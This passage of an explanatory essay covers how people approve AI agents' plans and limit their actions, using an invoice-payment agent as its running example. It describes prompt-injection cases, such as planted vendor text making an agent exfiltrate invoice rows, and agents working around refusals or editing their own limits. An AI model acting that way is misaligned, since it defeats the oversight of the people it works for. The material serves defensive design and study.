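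Abstract apps also suggest a better way to handle a failed payment tool than the goal reading does. The plan can describe acceptable substitutes, for example "any tool that pays by bank transfer from the company account without a fee, once the bank has confirmed that the first attempt failed". Her approval then covers a replacement that fits this description, but not the card service.

### What approving a plan permits in current products

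Most makers' documentation describes what changes when the user accepts a plan, but doesn't mention the different ways to interpret that approval. In several coding agents, accepting a plan mainly changes a setting for the whole session.

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores a project and proposes changes. It cannot edit files until the user approves, except in some terminal sessions where she has made it possible to bypass permissions. She can approve the same plan very narrowly or very broadly, depending on which of the menu's two main ways to say yes she picks, according to Anthropic's description of them. With "Yes, manually approve edits", she reviews each edit, which is close to the exact-steps reading. With "Yes, and use auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions in her place and blocks those that go beyond her request, target unrecognised infrastructure or seem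 to come from hostile content. This is closer to the goal reading, because the second model checks actions against her request and not against the steps of the plan.

In Devin Local, a coding agent from Cognition, what the first approval covers depends on the type of action. When the user clicks "Implement" on a plan, the agent switches to its Code mode. According to Cognition, this mode automatically approves edits inside the project, but shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools still need the user's consent unless she has a rule that allows them. The agent can therefore make project edits that the plan never mentioned, but may still have to ask before running a shell command that the plan described in detail.

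xAI's coding agent restores the earlier permission setting when plan mode ends. If a user switched on "always approve" in the morning, accepting a plan in the afternoon turns it back on, so how much she permits by accepting depends on a choice she made before the plan existed.

Claude in Chrome's classic side panel ties the approval more closely to the plan, since the user has to separately approve any website that isn't in the plan. Anthropic also prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode, so the bookkeeper could not use this product for the payment step even if she approved it. Notion offers plan approval for work other than coding and browsing, such as updating many rows of a database. The agent asks a few questions, writes a page describing what it will do, and makes the changes once the user accepts.

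In Claude Code, consent covers much less for dangerous actions than it does for plans. If auto mode blocks a forced push, which can overwrite colleagues' work in a shared project, the user can allow it in conversation, but she has to name the branch. Just saying "you can force-push" has no effect, and her permission normally covers one action. This is a sensible model for the invoice agent, where "you can pay invoices" should not release a payment to an unknown account.

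### Whether the approver's consent is informed

The bookkeeper cannot check every combination of payments that her approval would allow. With 30 invoices, there are more than a billion, even ignoring differences in amounts and accounts. If informed consent required her to inspect each one, nobody could approve a plan like this, where the payments depend on the results of an earlier step.

That standard is too strict. Consent to a set of outcomes can be informed if the person understands the description of the set and the worst outcomes in it. For example, a customer who sets up a direct debit lets the electricity company collect whatever the bill comes to. Few people would call her consent uninformed, because she knows who collects the money, what it is for and roughly how high a monthly bill could get.

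Under the procedure reading, the invoice plan fails this test because, in the worst case, it permits the agent to pay every open order into forgers' accounts, some more than once, until the company account is empty. The bookkeeper could not have guessed this from the prose version of the plan, so the approval screen should describe the worst outcome her approval allows. For this plan it might read: "This allows payments of any size to accounts the company has never used."

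If the designer only adds an alarming sentence like this to every plan with an open amount, people will probably soon stop reading it. The designer can also narrow the approval until its worst outcome is tolerable, for example "at most €15,000, only to accounts in your records". The bookkeeper can judge those limits in a few seconds, and they reduce the possible loss if she judges wrongly.

People seem to give plans some thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This is encouraging, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, and many single requests are for harmless commands. The figures also don't show whether users who accepted a plan understood what they had permitted.

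Some products go ahead with a plan if the user doesn't respond. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* described how Devin, by default, waited thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeded, unless the user clicked "Wait for my approval." According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, its coding agent Jules approves its own plan on a timer if the user navigates away. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent that reviews plans no person has approved, and reported a 9.5% reduction in task failures. The review improves the plans, but the user still hasn't consented to them. Going ahead without consent may be acceptable for code, which a developer can usually inspect and discard afterwards, but an agent making payments should treat silence as a refusal.

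## Asking again once the values are known

When the bookkeeper approved the plan, the agent didn't yet have the account number. It gets the number a few minutes later by reading the invoice, and can then show it to her before paying. Asking her to approve again gives her a chance to catch a wrong number, but only if she can tell from the request that something is wrong.

### How re-approval works

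In the invoice run, asking again would go like this:

1. The agent runs the plan up to a payment.
2. Software outside the model fills in the account and the amount, which completes the tool call.
3. The software stores the complete call and pauses the run.
4. It shows the bookkeeper the stored call, with the information she needs to judge it.
5. If she approves, it makes exactly that call and the run continues. If she refuses, it cancels the call.

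*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms from several companies that follow the same logic. The agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision.

If the call changes after the approver has looked at it, the approval no longer applies and the software should ask again. The facts behind the call can change too. Suppose the software requests approval on Friday, a colleague cancels the order over the weekend, and the approver says yes on Monday. The software should look up the order again before it pays.

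The bookkeeper may also want to correct a value instead of refusing the whole call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the arguments or adds context. A correction can affect later steps, so the prototype in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) recalculates the edited step and carries the change through to the steps after it. If that alters a value she has already approved, she needs to see the new one.

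The software also needs to define what a refusal covers. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach still respected the intended limit. If the bookkeeper refuses a payment to a certain account, the software should block that account for every payment tool until the run ends. Otherwise the agent may treat her refusal as a technical fault and try to work around it.

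### What the second request must show

For a supplier whose account has changed, the request might look like this:

```
Pay €400.00 to Brandt Paper, account ending 4471?

Source of the account:    invoice emailed on 12 November
Account in your records:  ending 8820, last paid in October
Source of the amount:     the same invoice
Amount on the order:      €400.00
Already done:             11 payments, €4,530 in total
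If you refuse:            Brandt Paper stays unpaid and goes on
                          your list. The 11 payments stand.
```

The first line gives the values, and the next four give their sources and what she had reason to expect. "Account ending 4471" looks like any other account number until she sees that it came by email and differs from the one in the company's records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists unclear provenance among the common failures between people and agents, along with users being unable to tell what an agent has already done.

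The last two items show her what would happen if she refused. Here, one supplier would go unpaid, which she could fix tomorrow. If the plan had put the confirmation emails before the payments, Brandt Paper would also be expecting money that wasn't coming, and she would have to write to them.

As with the plan, the software should take all of this from its own record, not from the agent's description. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the actual one. In one travel booking, the list showed a click on July 4th, but the screen showed July 9th.

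The request also has to describe the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 31 of them partly to uninformative requests. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier copying and the user's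 restriction.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
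| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of arranging them better is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens. Even with the best of the four screens, they approved almost one unsafe request in four, though the requests were invented, and a bookkeeper who knows her suppliers may do better.

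### Where to pause in the invoice run

The agent could ask before every payment, once before the first payment, or only about unusual items. If every invoice matches an order, the bookkeeper would get this many requests:

| When the agent asks | 30 ordinary invoices | 30 invoices, two with new accounts | 400 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every payment | 30 | 30 | 400 |
| Once, before the first payment | 1 list of 30 | 1 list of 30 | 1 list of 400 |
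| Only about unusual items | 0 | 2 | 1 about the number, plus any unusual payments |

If the agent asks before every payment, she sees each account before the money leaves. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best screen, 30 requests would take her about 17 minutes. She would also see each payment separately, so to catch a duplicate invoice at request 23, she would have to remember approving the first copy at request 6.

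The first payment is the plan's first irreversible step, so the agent can do all its reading beforehand, as Terraform does with existing data, and present one list with every value filled in. The structured plan has the payment inside the loop, so the designer would have to split that loop into one that reads and one that pays. The list shows the total and puts duplicates side by side. The approver should be able to refuse one row without delaying the other 29. But people skim long lists and can easily miss a false account number in row 23.

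Asking only about unusual items interrupts her least, but somebody has to define "unusual" in terms that software can check, such as an account that isn't in the records or an order the company has already paid. She won't be asked about a payment that is wrong in some other way. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time if there was no limit on the total, because none of the pieces triggered a request. Limiting the total stopped the attack every time.

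For this run, a single list with the unusual items at the top is best, because she sees the two changed accounts first.

In other tasks, the best place to pause depends on how much work a late discovery would waste. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose the user has checked everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*:

```
expected time =  time to check step j
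  + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × best remaining time from j
  + sum over each step m from i+1 to j of:
        P(the first error is at m)
        × ( time to find and correct it + time to redo m to j
            + best remaining time from m−1 )
```

An algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the checks that minimise the total. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with scheduled checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

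The formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. Nobody can reverse a transfer to a forger, so the check has to come before the payment, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

### Approving reading first and changes later

The single list is an example of staged authorization, in which the user first approves reading and then, after seeing the results, approves changes. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey of access control, the first approval must allow useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version already in use in GitHub Copilot Chat, which makes read-only calls in the code editor Visual Studio Code without asking the user, but asks before making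 any others.

In the invoice run, the first approval would let the agent read without access to the payment and email tools, and the second would cover the listed payments and their confirmations. The first approval still needs limits, because reading can disclose information. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that discloses records to another company by processing them with a hosted service.

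Staging fails when a value exists only after an irreversible step. This is harmless for the bank's payment reference, because the bookkeeper can approve in advance sending whatever reference the bank returns. A repair quote can be a harder case. Suppose a supplier will quote a price for fixing the office printer only after a non-refundable €150 inspection. The agent cannot find the price by reading, so it must spend the €150 before it can ask again with the price known. The bookkeeper may then accept a poor quote to avoid wasting the fee.

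She could approve a maximum repair price before the inspection, or the agent could ask the supplier for a binding upper estimate. If neither is possible, the agent should tell her, when it asks her to approve the inspection, that she will lose the €150 if she rejects the quote. She can then decide whether the information is worth the price.

### Prudentia: fewer requests through better planning

Staged authorization still requires a person to approve every change. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that plans its work so that fewer calls need approval. It extends FIDES, a system based on information-flow control.

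The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, an email from outside is untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A consequential tool call may run without approval if the model chose it without seeing untrusted data and the call's sensitive arguments are trusted. Separate rules cover calls that send data out. To keep the planning model's context trusted, the software hides untrusted data behind variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or have an isolated second model extract something from it. It can also expand the variable and read the contents, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted.

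Earlier systems did not give the planning model these rules, so it broke them unnecessarily. Prudentia gives its model both the labels and the rules. Before expanding a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

Kolluri and colleagues measure the need for human intervention in two ways. HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate":

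```
v(τ)      = number of calls in trace τ that break a rule
            and so need a person's approval
HITL load = sum of v(τ) over the tasks the agent completed
TCR@k     = share of all tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k
```

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone anything.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving calls. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and it needs ten approvals. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can do all ten items after that one request. The agent can skip the endorsement when it plans no consequential calls after reading.

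The number of approvals this saves depends on how many calls each source leads to. In the invoice run, each email leads to two calls, a payment and a confirmation, so endorsing the emails one at a time would replace 60 approvals with 30 endorsements. The agent could ask her to endorse all 30 at once, but she would still have to read them all before answering.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Each cell below gives the HITL load, followed by the TCR@0:

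| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential call | 59.4; 28.0% | 48.2; 24.3% | 52.0; 35.1% |
| Same agent, asks only if a rule requires it | 39.4; 38.4% | 32.4; 35.5% | 40.4; 43.4% |
| FIDES | 7.8; 50.3% | 18.8; 50.1% | 41.3; 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8; 42.5% | 16.4; 59.1% | 7.3; 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 79.5% of tasks with at most one request each, and allowing more requests hardly raised that figure. GPT-4o is an exception, because FIDES made fewer requests than Prudentia with it. This may be partly because requests were counted only for completed tasks, and FIDES completed fewer (56.3% against 61.4%). All these models are now old, but the newest benefited most from being given the rules.

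On WASP, which tests browser agents against planted instructions, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what other people had written, so the result is weak evidence about plans with dependent steps.

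Kolluri and colleagues measure the HITL load on runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every request in a completed task. They also assume that a person would stop any harmful call produced by an attack. Their figures measure how often the agent interrupts the user, but not how well the user reviews each request.

Careful review matters more with endorsement because each approval permits more. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry it out without asking again. A forged invoice's account number is also still wrong after the user endorses it. There is little practical experience with endorsement. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 commercial agents in April 2026 and found that 15 had approval during the run, but none let users assign trust labels.

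### Whether people catch the errors

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human review of both an agent's plans and its later steps. Each of the 248 participants did six everyday tasks with a GPT-3.5 agent in a simulation. Three tasks started with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

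Few people noticed that the flawed plans were wrong. Among those who could not edit, between 3% and 21% said they distrusted them, depending on the task. Editing helped with one flawed plan but made the correct plans worse on average. In an alarm-setting task, 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups without editing got the right result, compared with 75% and 82% in the two groups with editing.

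The trip-planning task is the closest to re-approval. Its plan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Nobody could have caught this by reviewing the plan, because the agent had not yet chosen an itinerary. Reviewing each action helped, but most results were still wrong. Participants who did so got a correct result in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. Across the other tasks, reviewing actions brought no significant improvement.

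The exact rates are a poor guide to how a bookkeeper would perform, because GPT-3.5 is very old and no participant had real money at stake. One of the flaws was also hard for a newcomer to recognise, which was that a step contained two currency transactions when the system could turn each step into only one action.

Newer studies also find that people miss errors when they review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident than with the old display. Many justified a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

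In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake by carefully comparing 30 payments with 30 invoices without checking the company's records, so the request shouldn't rely on her to think of that check.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or deny every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.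 They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

So asking people less often did not make them more careful. The experiment doesn't establish why, and the two rates are not strictly comparable because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. A real user might also welcome some of the extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

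Asking too often can also reduce safety. Interviewees and survey participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety is highest when the agent asks about only some actions. The best rate depends on how quickly the reviewer tires, and the ranking of policies in *Approve What, Exactly?* also changed with its assumptions about fatigue. Neither paper gives a safe number of requests per day.

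People also disagree about which requests matter. When reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on a general idea of "risky" actions to decide when to ask the bookkeeper.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how many errors people detect, how long they take and how well they recover, rather than only noting that an approval button exists. For the invoice agent, the designer could put ten false account numbers into a practice month and count how many the bookkeeper refuses. If she approves four, the list needs a better layout, or software should block unknown accounts before they reach her.

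## Approving limits instead of exact values

A rule that blocks unknown accounts works even if the bookkeeper overlooks the false number in row 23. She can approve the rule before anybody knows which accounts the invoices will name, and software can then apply it to every payment. A parameter envelope is a set of such rules, and the agent asks her only about values that fall outside it.

### Six kinds of limit

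| Kind | Example from the invoice plan | What the software needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed list | Only accounts in the company's records | The records |
| Range | At most €1,000 per payment | The amount |
| Relation to an earlier value | No more than the amount on the order | The order found in step 3 |
| Count | At most 40 payments | The number of payments so far |
| Running total | At most €15,000 in all | The sum of the payments so far |
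| Deadline | No payments after 18:00 on Friday | A clock |

Enforcing a limit on a count or total requires a record of earlier calls that survives a crash. If the agent restarts after 20 payments and the software begins again at zero, the agent can make 60 payments under a limit of 40. The record should also include payments that may have gone through. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes software that reserves one permitted use before sending a call and restores it only after confirming that the call did not run, so a payment that timed out still counts.

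An allowed list can miss errors that a relation would catch. If the agent copies a different supplier's account number, the number passes the list because the company has paid that account before. To catch the mistake, the rule has to say that the account must be the one on file for the supplier named on the invoice. The approval screen could therefore show these limits below the plan:

```
Limits on pay:
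    to       the account on file for invoice.supplier
    amount   at most €1,000 per payment
    count    at most 40 payments for November
    total    at most €15,000 for November

If a payment would break a limit, hold it and ask.
```

With these limits, the software asks the bookkeeper one question about the colleague's €9,000 printer. The 45 invoices of €600 are each within the limit on single payments, but the 26th would take the total past €15,000. If the agent does all its reading first, the software can ask her before any payment is made.

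The words "for November" matter too. Without them, the agent could start a second run on the same approval and spend another €15,000.

### The worst loss that the limits permit

To judge an envelope, the bookkeeper needs to know the most money that could go astray in any run that stays within it. For payments, this is easy to calculate:

```
worst loss = the smaller of
                 number of payments × maximum per payment
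                 and the limit on the total

without a limit on the total:   40 × €1,000 = €40,000
with one:                       €15,000
```

The next table adds the limits one at a time.

| Limits she approves | Most that can leave the account | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 per payment | Everything in it | Anyone |
| Also 40 payments | €40,000 | Anyone |
| Also €15,000 in total | €15,000 | Anyone |
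| Also the account on file | €15,000 | Suppliers the company already knows |

Once the total has a limit, a limit on the number of payments rarely matters. Fifteen payments of €1,000 use up the total, and the agent reaches 40 payments first only if they average less than €375. The limit on the number is still worth keeping because it also limits bank fees and confirmation emails.

Suppose a woman lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices up to a total of €15,000, and she expects to spend about €12,000. If the agent processes an attacker's invoices first, he could take the whole €15,000, not just the €3,000 she didn't expect to spend, and leave the honest suppliers unpaid. She should therefore approve a total only if she could bear losing all of it.

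The account rule leaves the worst case at €15,000 but makes it much less serious. Money paid to a forger is probably lost, but if the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the bookkeeper can ask for a refund or deduct the money from next month's bill. The rule depends on the accuracy of the company's records, so the agent must not be able to edit them during the run. Otherwise it could widen its own limits by adding an account.

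Two more rules, "no more than the amount on the order" and "one payment per order", would stop the agent from paying inflated or duplicate invoices. It could then pay a known supplier only for something the company had ordered, though it might still pay for goods that never arrived.

### How attackers use the room inside a limit

A dishonest supplier who is owed €400 and knows about the €1,000 limit has a reason to bill €999. Cryptocurrency traders face the same problem, and researchers have calculated how far an attacker will push the price.

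On a decentralised exchange, a trader swaps one coin for another with a pool, a program that holds both. The price depends on how much of each coin the pool holds when the trade runs. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (2022) explains that traders may not know those amounts in advance, so they have to set a slippage tolerance, which is how much worse than expected the price can be. A trader who expects 100 coins and sets a tolerance of 1% will accept as few as 99. Much like the bookkeeper, she is approving a limit on a value that doesn't exist yet.

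Anyone can see trades that are waiting to run. In a sandwich attack, the attacker buys the same coin just before the trader, which raises the price she pays, and sells it again just after. If he raises the price too much, her trade fails and he earns nothing from it. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) gives the condition for her trade to go through and the attacker's most profitable choice:

```
her trade goes through if:    received ≥ (1 − s) × expected
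the attacker earns most if:   received = (1 − s) × expected

s = her slippage tolerance
```

The attacker therefore leaves her with exactly the worst result she agreed to. For example, suppose a pool holds 1,000 each of coins A and B and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. A trader pays in 10 A and would normally receive 9.90 B. Ignoring fees, her tolerance determines what the attack costs her:

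| Her tolerance | The attacker first pays in | She receives | The attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.1 A | 9.41 B | 0.50 A |
| 10% | 54.4 A | 8.91 B | 1.01 A |

By doubling her tolerance, she doubles his profit, although she is making the same trade in the same pool.

According to *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025), attackers' profit peaks at a certain price, and they stop there even if the victim's tolerance would let them go further. The attack may also lose money in a very large pool, where one trade barely moves the price. But a trader with a modest tolerance in a small pool should expect to get the worst price she allows.

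She can't solve the problem by setting a very low tolerance, because ordinary price changes would then make her trade fail. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) described this dilemma, and *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) found that no fixed tolerance consistently both prevents attacks and avoids needless failures. Two popular exchanges nevertheless suggested the same tolerance to every user for every trade.

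A flat limit of €1,000 per payment has the same weakness. It would allow a supplier who bills €80 a month to be overpaid by up to €920, and it would block payment for another supplier's genuine €1,100 order. A limit equal to the amount on each order would work for both suppliers.

An invoice forger can't look up the bookkeeper's limits as easily as a sandwich attacker can look up a trader's, but he can guess a round number or send invoices for rising amounts until the payments stop. An agent that negotiates prices could also give the limit away. If a repair firm learns that the agent may spend €1,000, it has little reason to quote €600. For such tasks, the designer should keep the limit in the software that checks the payment, not in the agent's prompt.

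### Arguments that resist limits

Software can compare two amounts or look up an account in a list, but it has no such test for whether an email is true and harmless. It can limit the email's length, ban links or require certain phrases, but these rules would not stop a polite, 20-word email in which the agent admits that the company broke a contract.

The invoice plan mostly avoids the problem because its confirmation emails follow a template. Only the payment reference changes, and the software can compare it with the one the bank returned. Designers should use templates like this wherever they can. If the agent has to write freely, designers can still limit the recipients, the attachments and the number of emails, but a person should read the text before it is sent. The list of unmatched invoices can be sent without review because only the bookkeeper receives it.

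An agent's choice between acceptable options is also hard to limit. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to buy a printer for at most €500 from an approved shop. Text planted in a product description may persuade the agent to buy a poor printer for €499, which satisfies both limits. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for enforcing rules on tool calls, excludes such attacks from its scope, along with attacks that affect only the agent's written answers.

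An attack on a written answer may involve no unusual tool call. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted instruction to recommend a certain hotel. Its system therefore uses a separate model to look for and remove such instructions from tool results before the results enter the agent's memory. This may help, but a model can miss an instruction, whereas checking an amount against a €1,000 limit doesn't fail because of clever wording.

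### A laboratory run within approved limits

In a chemistry experiment from November 2026, approved limits let an agent work for hours without asking anything. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected the agent to an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. They wanted to know which of six oxidants, at which of four strengths, would produce the most of a certain dye. People prepared a plate with 24 wells for the reactions and four for controls. The agent then decided which well to measure next, interpreted the results and chose which measurements to repeat.

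The agent first drafted the limits, and a researcher approved them. They covered:

- the objective and the measure of success
- the instrument's settings, called the method
- the volume of each injection, where one injection is one measurement of one sample
- the number of injections
- the wells the agent could use.

The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. Even then, the agent could only submit requests to operate the instrument. Software checked these requests against the limits and the instrument's state.

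The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project workspace. In the longest period without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate worked best, and a separate analysis of the same measurements agreed. The software refused or postponed 12 requests, all within the first 52 minutes:

| Reason | Requests |
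|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet given the agent permission to act | 1 |
| The agent had already created the campaign, the set of measurements under one approval | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

The software told the agent the reason for each refusal, and the agent adjusted. This is good evidence that an agent can cope with refusals, but little evidence of how well the limits work, because none of the 12 refusals tested the limit on injections or involved a forbidden method or well. Most prevented duplicates or conflicts over the instrument, which any automated system might cause.

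The researcher first approved 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for a measurement of every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The researcher was entitled to change the limit, and Liu and colleagues report the workaround as a weakness. But if the limit in the record can change without an approval, nobody can later rely on the record to establish what the researcher approved.

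The campaign used 20 injections, so it would have stayed within even the original limit. The instrument performed another 12 that didn't count towards the limit, 11 before the approval and one to test the method. A designer who sets a limit therefore has to decide which calls count towards it. In the invoice plan, for example, a payment that the bookkeeper makes by hand during the run should probably count towards the €15,000.

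The limit on injections may also have changed how the agent worked. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns on the stored measurements to test the agent's choices when it could not measure everything. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, was told its budget, which ranged from one injection to 28. With eight or more, it always identified the best well. It typically reached that well at about the seventh injection, versus an average of 14.5 in random order. But with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and didn't measure the best one until the 21st.

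Only one simulation had a budget of 28, so this may have been chance. But an agent with a large budget plausibly has less reason to choose carefully, so an approver who raises a limit to avoid interruptions should also say whether the agent should finish quickly or cover everything.

Staying within the limits also doesn't make an experiment safe. The software checked whether a request was within the approved campaign but had no test for whether the chemicals might explode.

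### Setting and widening the limits

The bookkeeper can write four limits herself, but few users would do this for every task. In the laboratory, the agent drafted the limits and a person approved them. Other systems let a model write the limits without anyone's approval, which makes it more important to control later changes to them.

In Progent, a model reads the user's request and writes rules for each tool's arguments. The rules can compare numbers, check lists and match patterns in text. Each rule applies to a single call, so it can cap a payment at €1,000 but can't cap all payments at €15,000 in total. Software could enforce the total by lowering the maximum payment as the money runs out, for example to €600 after €14,400 of payments.

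The model can propose new rules as the run produces results. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, then compares the calls that the old and new rules allow:

```
A(P) = the set of calls that rules P allow

narrowing:   A(new) ⊆ A(old)    takes effect automatically
expansion:   any other change   needs approval
```

Suppose the model's update lowers the maximum payment to €100 but adds one account. This counts as an expansion because the new rules allow a payment that the old ones did not. Classifying updates this way prevents a new permission from going unnoticed among new restrictions.

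In tests on AgentDojo, the set of office and banking tasks that Kolluri and colleagues also used, only 6% of the updates needed approval. Fixed rules already allowed harmless reading tools, which probably lowered this figure. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it, even when the software approved every expansion automatically. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion.

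Narrowing a rule never adds a permission, but the value that remains may still be wrong. If the first rule allows payments to any account and the agent then reads a forged invoice, the model may narrow the rule to the forger's account. The solver will accept this because the new set of allowed accounts is smaller. The initial rule can't prevent that change, because the model writes it after reading only "pay November's invoices", which doesn't specify the right accounts. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that Progent hardly helped against attacks that changed an argument.

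DRIFT also starts from the user's request alone. Before reading any outside data, a model writes a list of tool calls and a checklist of the arguments each one should have. If the agent later wants to call a tool that isn't on the list, the response depends on what the tool does:

1. If it only reads data, the call goes ahead.
2. If it changes data or contacts an outside party, another model judges whether the call fits the user's request.
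3. If that model thinks it does, the software adds the call to the plan. If not, the software asks the user.

On AgentDojo, DRIFT cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4%. Li, Liu and colleagues counted every question to the user as a refusal, so the results don't show how people would answer. DRIFT's method is close to the goal reading of an approval, so it could also let the invoice agent switch to a card service after a timeout. Shi and colleagues object that DRIFT relies on a model's judgement with no fixed check behind it.

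In ToolFence, a model turns the request into specific permissions. Each permission covers one tool and limits where its arguments may come from, at which stage of the task it can be used, and how many times. Ordinary code then checks each call against these permissions. If the agent needs a permission it doesn't have, the software records the exact call as a proposal, and an isolated model approves or rejects it. After an approval, the agent has to make the call again, and the code checks it against the new permission.

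Li, Cao and Xiao tested how much each restriction contributes. In a set of banking tasks, a permission that named only the tool let through 89% of unauthorised calls. Restricting the source of the arguments reduced this to 85%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and adding a number of uses reduced it to 6%. No version rejected a legitimate call. These reductions depend heavily on which attacks the test included, because the researchers deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and calls that reused a spent permission. Still, the last reduction shows that a simple limit on the number of uses can stop attacks that more elaborate rules let through.

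Reviewing proposals is useful because the first set of permissions is often incomplete. In another test, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with these reviews and 35.8% without them. Attacks succeeded about equally often, at 5.1% with reviews and 4.8% without.

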